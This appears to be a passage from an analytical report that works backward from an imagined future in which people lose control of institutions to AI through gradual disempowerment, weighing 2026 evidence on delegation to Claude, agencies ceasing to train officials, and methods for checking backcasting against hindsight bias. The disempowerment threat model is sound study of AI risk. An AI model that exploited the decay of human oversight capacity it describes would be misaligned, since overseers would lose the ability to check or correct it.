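Nothing looks wrong in 2028. Claims move faster, costs fall, and the experienced officials are still there to catch mistakes. Something like this first stage may already be visible in the labour market. IBTimes UK's *MIT Report Finds That AI Isn't Killing Jobs, It's Reorganizing Them* mentions studies in which employment fell among younger workers in highly automatable roles, while employment among older workers in the same fields fell less or rose. An employer that stops hiring beginners but keeps its experts doesn't run short of skill until the experts leave. Those studies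 can't show that such a shortage will happen, since employers may start hiring beginners again.

The number of trainees is the figure to track. If agencies hired about 830 a year, the number of capable officials would fall to around 5,600 and stay there. Those officials would cost about $340 million a year, roughly a ninth of the $3 billion the systems save. They would also need real cases to practise on, so the systems would have to leave about a ninth of the work to people. A country that wanted to be able to recover in four years would need 2,500 trainees a year and would give up a third of the saving.

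Reversing course is easy at first, because an agency can hire trainees the following year. Each year of delay makes it harder, and the people who could have decided otherwise have often left by the time the shortage appears. The clearest decision point is at the finance ministry, which could refuse to count the last ninth of the posts as savings.

Other industries already keep people capable of overseeing machines. *Humans in the Loop*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), points out that airline pilots and utility operators have long supervised automated systems, and that there are guidelines for doing it well. An agency that followed such guidelines and kept recruiting could use the same AI systems without reaching this point.

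The step is almost necessary for this end state. Even if agencies kept hiring and training, the work might become too complicated for anyone to do by hand, as Christiano expects. The date also depends heavily on the assumption that 15% of capable officials leave each year. At 10%, the fall would take 21 years, and the end state couldn't arrive before 2047 even if every agency had stopped hiring in 2026.

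### 2026: people hand over the work

The path has to end in the present, with the delegation people are already choosing. The evidence about that delegation is much better than any about 2040, and some of the most striking figures come from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic reported in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a public share sale, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Next Web had reported a figure of 80% in June, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the share rose quickly. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A company about to sell shares has a reason to present its product as useful, but it also faces legal penalties for false statements in a filing.

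The 90% is a share of code, so it doesn't show how much of the thinking Claude did. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive at that share, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. According to The Next Web, human review of code had become the bottleneck by June, so people were still checking it. More importantly for the exercise, the figure doesn't show whether the engineers could still do the work without Claude.

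In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is closer to the exercise's concern because leading the work involves judgement. In another Anthropic test, which The Next Web describes, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

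But Claude led that 26% under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure also doesn't show how often supervisors overruled Claude or whether they could have managed without it. In the same post, Anthropic published measures of how well people oversee its AI agents, and an analyst of disempowerment should follow those most closely.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR said that much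 of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was also measuring speed, and a company can speed up without losing control of its direction.

Studies of Claude's users suggest that people still do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do, and Claude decided how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction, which gives employers a reason to keep experts.

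In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study its usage data. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that in more than half of the conversations it examined, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, though, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. The lab also noted that people varied in how well they understood the result. An official in 2042 who directs a system without understanding its work would count as "setting the direction" in this kind of data.

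*Who's in Charge?* tried to measure disempowerment in chatbot use by having AI classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, was the most common severe kind and appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users rated conversations with more of this potential more highly, which matters because people rarely resist something they like.

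The researchers stress that these rates measure potential for harm in single conversations. They found signs of actual harm less often, though they think they missed some, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They also don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars wouldn't qualify. But this exercise is mostly about lost skills. Software, where people have delegated most, has the lowest rates, so a society could follow this path to 2045 while its chatbots' rates stayed low throughout. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their concern is not independent of the theory. They were hardly looking for reassurance, though, which makes the low rates more credible.

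Armstrong and Shah studied more than 20 large companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where companies used generative AI, workers increasingly supervised processes they had once carried out themselves. Customer service staff, for instance, sometimes monitored a bot's conversation with a customer. This resembles the early part of the exercise, but Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. Some uses needed as much expertise as before, or more, and the most mature projects often relied on advice from experts close to the work.

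The study can't show what happens to skills over 14 years. According to MIT Sloan, the interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, when companies were mostly experimenting with much weaker systems than those of late 2026. The companies also weren't a random sample. The study is better evidence that employers had a choice in how they used AI, since companies with access to similar tools used them differently.

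The delegation of 2026 is necessary for the end state, because machines can't run a government that never delegated work to them. But it is a very weak warning sign, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people delegate to AI in almost every future. EconoTimes reports that Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, culture, policy and law. They leave open what level should prompt action, and none of the evidence from 2026 settles that. Most of it measures how much people delegate. A company would learn more about its position on this path from a yearly drill without AI, like the one for the city's water supply.

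Nothing in the 2026 evidence shows that the delegation is already hard to undo, but competition may make it so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI does a growing share of its AI development. If that is right, Anthropic already cannot refuse to delegate and stay competitive, 18 years before the imaginary finance minister faces the same problem. Anthropic still has identifiable people in charge, since its co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and an independent trust will generally be able to elect a majority of the directors.

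### Pressure in the other direction

The path so far leaves out whatever might prevent the loss. Three such pressures were visible in late 2026.

In a poll that AP-NORC published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. A party that promised to require human fallbacks in government might find plenty of support. But the question was about speed, and people can think AI is moving too fast and still prefer a benefits office that answers in a day. The poll also can't show whether anyone will act on the public's view, which is worth watching. If a majority this large gets no response for a decade, that would be modest evidence that the public has little influence, though its influence on this subject was perhaps already weak.

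Some of the people building AI also want a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in November he set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

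Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. But Amodei announced in his essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which partly contradicts that conclusion. Six weeks is short, and The Next Web had reported in June that a single company's pause would mostly change who was in the lead.

Even if Amodei's proposals became law, they would affect this path only indirectly. They deal with how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is, but a welfare ministry could lose its skilled staff even if the AI system replacing them never improved again. The proposals would give institutions more time, which helps only if the finance ministry uses it to keep hiring trainees. A government that can block a training run does at least keep control over that decision.

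The third pressure is that institutions change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will mostly set the pace of its effects. The MIT study partly supports this, because companies were slow to turn their experiments into routine use. Anthropic's jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is evidence against it, though an AI company faces far fewer legal and practical obstacles to using AI than a tax office does.

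If agencies took until 2035 to adopt the systems and stop hiring, the country would still have about 9,800 capable officials in 2045, could rebuild in eight years, and would not reach the end state until 2049. Slow adoption alone would only postpone the loss, but it would give people seven more years to notice the problem and change the hiring policy. Kapoor and colleagues recommend using such time for institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. However, slow institutions would also be slow to rebuild, which could prolong the loss.

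### What the exercise added

| Juncture | Necessary for this end state? | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers can't afford to refuse | Yes, by definition | Assumed: it is part of the end state |
| Too few people can do the work | Yes, by definition | Assumed, but the exercise supplied the threshold of 5,600 |
| The state stops depending on wages | No | Assumed: it comes from Kulveit and colleagues' argument |
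| Agencies keep no fallback | Nearly | The exercise, though Kulveit and colleagues had already described employers ending training |
| People delegate in 2026 | Yes, but it also happens in almost every other future | Assumed: any path from the present has to start here |

Of the elements in this story, only the missing fallback came from working backward. Asking what had to be true before 2042 led to the decision to stop hiring, which had to happen by 2031 at the latest. Someone extrapolating from the good service of 2028 would have had little reason to consider that decision. Working backward also showed that the tax change, which is prominent in the published theory, could be removed from the story without changing the ending.

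The 2031 date is only as reliable as two invented figures, the share of skilled staff who leave each year and the time it takes to train a replacement. A real ministry could look up both in its personnel records.

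## Checks against finding only what one expected

Personnel records could correct a wrong figure in the history of 2045, but they wouldn't reveal a cause its author had overlooked. An analyst who expects lost skills to be the problem will look up the figures on lost skills. Several procedures could make overlooked causes easier to notice, though the evidence for them is uneven and some are expensive.

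### Explaining more than one outcome

The best-tested remedy for the explanation effect is to explain a second outcome. Hirt and Markman tried this in three experiments. In one, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had given two risky and two cautious answers in a test. A control group explained nothing. The other students explained why risk-taking might make firefighters better at their job, why it might make them worse, why it might make no difference, or any two of these. Everyone rated the relationship between risk-taking and job performance from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). Students who explained only a benefit gave 10.1 on average, and those who explained only a harm gave 5.9. The groups that explained two possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, about the same as the control group (8.2).

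In another experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division of the 1993 season and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first.

| What the fans explained beforehand | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a rival they chose | 45% |
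| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to win, left the bias in place, but explaining a win by a believable rival removed it. Fans who explained a believable rival's win also gave a higher ranking to the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win the division, even when their task had been to explain a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs. Hirt and Markman conclude that a believable second explanation prompts people to consider further outcomes on their own.

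Removing the bias only returned people to the estimates they would have made without the exercise. The control group gave the Expos a 46% chance and considered the Phillies about equally likely to win. If they would have given the Phillies 46% as well, only 8% was left for the other five teams, so their estimate for the Expos was probably already too high. An analyst who explains two futures for 2060 may likewise return to a poor prior.

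Asking people for many alternatives can make the known outcome seem more likely, as it did when they had to list ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended differently. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker) reports a second experiment on the same war, in which students judged the reported outcome rather than the alternative. Students who hadn't read the ending put one side's chance of winning at 48%, and those who had read that this side won put it at 58%. Those who also had to list ten alternatives put it at 68%, and the harder they found the task, the more likely they thought the reported outcome was.

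Students who had to find only two gave 54%, which was not reliably different from 58%. With about 20 students per group, the experiment shows fairly clearly that a long list can backfire but gives only weak evidence that a short one helps. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire when people listed 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. The effect disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. A workshop leader could therefore ask for two or three alternatives and explain that more are hard to think of because nobody knows much about 2060.

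This takes perhaps an extra hour. Telling participants to be objective would be quicker, but in the experiments in *Considering the opposite*, asking people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their judgement more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

Analysts can also keep the end state and change the history, as in the version of the 2045 story without the tax change. According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias can shrink when people consider other causes of the same outcome.

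### Opposite end states

These experiments were about how likely an outcome seems. To learn something about causes, organisers could give separate teams opposite end states. Half the teams would hear that people in their country had lost their influence by 2060, and the other half that people still ran their own institutions. Each team would explain its own future without knowing about the other, and an outsider would then compare the causes they named. With ten teams on each side, the results might look like this:

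| Cause | Teams explaining disempowerment | Teams explaining lasting human control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments rely on AI for advice | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.1 |
| Agencies stop training people to do the work | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 |
| A serious AI accident | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.7 |

Reliance on AI advice is common on both sides here, like the commuter's coffee. The accident also appears on both sides, but one group of teams thinks it leads to emergency powers and the other thinks it leads to better laws. Teams should therefore write down what each cause did as well as its name.

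The ratio resembles a likelihood ratio, but it measures how often teams name a step, not how often the step happens. If all the participants have read the same accounts of disempowerment, a ratio of 7 may show only that they share a theory. The comparison is more useful for giving a suspected cause less weight. If even people who think a step is dangerous include it in their histories of a good future, then by their own account it is a poor warning sign.

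Given the Marlins result, participants who find lasting human control absurd will probably write a thin history of it and remain as convinced of disempowerment as before. Organisers could instead ask each participant to write about the best outcome they find believable, since letting fans choose the rival worked well in the baseball experiment.

One team on each side isn't enough. If every team has a 50% chance of naming some cause whatever its end state, two teams will disagree about it half the time by luck. With five teams on each side, the chance that all five on one side name it and none on the other do is about 1 in 500. Across 50 causes, there is still roughly a 10% chance of at least one such fluke. Ten teams of five people would require 50 participants, and the RAND workshop had 12.

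Separate teams also lose the benefit that Hirt and Markman found, because in their experiments the same person explained both outcomes. Teams could regain some of it by swapping end states at the end of the day, after the outsider has collected their lists.

### Recording beliefs first

Before they learn the end state, participants can spend 15 minutes alone writing down which causes they expect and how strongly they believe in each. Memory is a poor substitute because, as Sanna and colleagues explain, people who learn how something turned out reconstruct their earlier expectations from what they now know, and often wrongly conclude that they saw it coming. Participants who have just thought of a new cause might similarly feel they had always believed in it.

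A written record also has a weakness, because people forget to list things they know, as the business students did with their internship objectives. A cause that appears only on the second list may be one the participant already knew. A comparison group can correct for this. Suppose participants who work backward name five causes that weren't on their first lists, and others who just spend the same time thinking about the question again name four. Working backward then accounts for about one of the five.

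The firefighter experiment shows why such a baseline matters. A score of 7, the midpoint of the scale, meant no relationship, but the control group averaged 8.2 because students already tended to think that risk-taking helps. Students who explained why there might be no relationship averaged 8.1. Without the control group, a researcher might have concluded that explaining why there was no relationship had made them believe in one.

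Someone also has to decide whether "officials lose their expertise" and "nobody can check the systems" are the same cause. Two people should sort the causes separately, without knowing which lists came first. When Hirt and Markman had two people count the relationships students mentioned in written answers, the two agreed 91% of the time, but causes of disempowerment are probably harder to sort.

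The record lets other people see what changed. It won't necessarily make participants less biased, since the study of scientists' posters found no sign that writing down a plan protected the scientists from hindsight bias.

### Checking the path forward

A team that has worked backward can then work forward along the same path to see whether it leads to the future they started from. Hines, Schutte and Romero did this in *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* for the US Forest Service, which had scenarios for North American forests in 2090 and wanted nearer-term versions it could use for planning. They divided three of the scenarios into 12 factors each, such as technology, the economy and the forest agencies' mission. For each factor, they worked back from 2090 to 2060, then to 2035.

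In the bleakest scenario, the military has completely taken over firefighting by 2090. In 2060 it works permanently with the forest agencies, and in 2035 the agencies can no longer cope using traditional methods and get temporary help from others. The team then followed each path forward, judged whether it was plausible, and adjusted it where needed. Hines summarizes this step as forecasting from 2035 to 2060 and comparing the forecasts for plausibility.

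Hines and colleagues don't say which paths they adjusted or why, so their article shows how the procedure is done but gives little evidence that it works. The same people also worked in both directions, so they already knew where each path was supposed to lead, which makes almost any step toward it look natural. Having a new team work forward from the earlier state, without seeing the endpoint, would be a harder test.

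Such a team might receive a description of the invented country in 2036. Agencies stopped hiring trainees eight years ago, about 13,600 of the 50,000 capable officials remain, and services run well. The team has to predict what the country will look like in 2042. In the backward story, the number of capable officials falls to 5,100, but the new team might expect a system failure to embarrass a minister, after which agencies start hiring again.

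This mismatch shows that the backward story works only if nothing alarms the government between 2028 and 2042. Its author never mentioned this condition because the end state seemed to guarantee it. Once people notice the condition, they can act on it, for instance by holding a yearly drill without the system to raise the alarm deliberately.

A different mismatch occurs when the new team considers the later state possible but thinks several others are just as likely. The analyst should then lower the probability of the path, because the step is only one of several that could have come next.

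Forward reasoning can also overlook causes. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one with medical professionals and two with undergraduates, in which people neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect but not from effect to cause. This is one of the few experimental results that favour working backward. A forward team that considers whether the hiring freeze leads to a skill shortage may forget that the work could also become too complicated for anyone, and so underestimate the chance of a shortage. A mismatch between the forward and backward reasoning is therefore a reason to re-examine a step, but doesn't prove that the step is wrong.

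Checking one path might take a second team half a day, and the total time rises quickly as the analysis gets more detailed. Hines and colleagues had 36 paths to check, from 12 factors in each of three scenarios.

### Testing on the past

None of these checks shows whether backward reasoning finds real causes, because nobody can look up what happened by 2060, although people can look up how earlier groups lost their influence. Bendor and colleagues describe a related idea called pastcasting, in which planners imagine a present they would have preferred and work back to the points where history could have turned toward it. For example, a planner might imagine that electric cars had become the norm long ago and ask what would have had to happen.

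Pastcasting is meant to stretch the imagination, and its end state never came about, so its answers can't be checked against a record. Bendor and colleagues also describe "recasting", which some planners use to check a simulation by feeding it old data and comparing its predictions with what happened. This tests forward prediction, but a test of backward reasoning would need to reason backward from an outcome that did happen and compare the answers with the record.

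The British monarchy, one of Duvenaud's comparisons, is a possible test case. In 1680 the English king chose his ministers, directed foreign policy and could refuse to approve laws. By 1900 the monarch still did most of this in name but decided very little. Teams would receive descriptions of the country in 1680 and 1900 and write the history in between. Historians would list the important steps beforehand, such as Parliament's growing control over money, the last time a monarch refused to approve a bill, in 1708, and the last time one dismissed a government, in 1834.

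The English aristocracy could be a second case. Duvenaud pointed out to Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. Yet they largely missed out on the new wealth.

Many participants would know some of this history. Asking them to forget it wouldn't work, since Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an outcome they had read. Organisers could remove names and dates, but an island kingdom with a parliament is easy to recognise. They could also choose less familiar countries, ask everyone afterwards to guess the country, and separately analyse the answers of those who guessed correctly.

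History also offers cases with the opposite outcome. Denmark's king became an absolute ruler in the 1660s, and a team could explain that too. If teams blame the English king's decline on his need for money, historians can check whether kings who kept their power needed money just as badly. An analyst working backward from an imagined 2060 cannot make that comparison, because 2060 has not happened yet.

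A team's history could differ from the record and still be reasonable. Bendor and colleagues stress that many paths could have led to any given present, so a team might describe a way the monarchy could have lost its power but didn't. Organisers would therefore need several cases, and other teams reasoning forward from 1680 for comparison. If the backward teams named more of the historians' steps, that would support the method, though indirectly, because kings lost their power to other people, not to machines.

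It isn't clear that anyone has run such a test. In 2021, Bendor and colleagues wrote that they had not yet come across a complete application even of pastcasting, and that one group of planners who reported using it hadn't explained how. The torpedo experiment with pre-mortems comes closest, but it concerned a single project. A historical test would take the most work of any check here, since historians would have to prepare several disguised cases, but its results would be relevant to every later exercise.

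### Help from language models

Language models could reduce the work involved in many of these checks, but they might repeat published stories instead of widening the range of causes. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested how AI affects teams that try to foresee a product's benefits and risks. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, who discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating kidney transplants. Some teams could use an AI tool that offered hints, suggested ideas and grouped the ideas on the board.

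For the chatbot, teams with the tool produced 48% more ideas. Raters also scored their ideas higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility, but not on the two measures of creativity. For the kidney system, the gains were smaller and limited to more distinctive risks and more effective remedies. The paper's text gives a 22% increase in ideas for that system, but the counts in its results table imply about 40%.

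Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people thought of were more systemic and long-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model itself could do. Human disempowerment is a systemic, long-term risk, so this suggests that the tool would be least helpful for finding the kind of risks an analyst of disempowerment most needs to find.

The evidence has limits. The ten workshops covered two products and up to three methods, or about one workshop for each combination, so a few talkative people could account for some of the differences. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. Govers and colleagues shortlisted backcasting but tested two other methods, one of which works forward from a trend to its consequences. Their raters judged whether ideas were plausible, not whether they were true.

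Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, replaced the human team with a single model playing a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. Anyone can trace how the panel reached a decision in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. The panel is easy to rerun, so opposite end states could be given to a hundred panels instead of ten teams. But one model produced all five voices, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to five. Using different models for the experts, as Ross and Ross suggest, would help somewhat, though those models probably learned from much of the same text.

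A model's dependence on published text can help analysts judge which causes are new. If an analyst runs a model a hundred times on the same end state, the causes that keep appearing are probably ones people have already written about. A cause that a human team names but that never appears in the model's output is more likely to be new, and worth testing early. It may also be missing because it is silly, so its absence doesn't show whether the cause is real.

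Organisers should bring in the model only after participants have handed in their own lists. Several participants in the study by Govers and colleagues preferred to come up with ideas first, and one said that teams short of time became "less critical of what the tool said". Participants found the tool's grouping of ideas its most useful feature. The model could also do a first sort of the causes on hundreds of lists, and the two human sorters could then check the doubtful cases.
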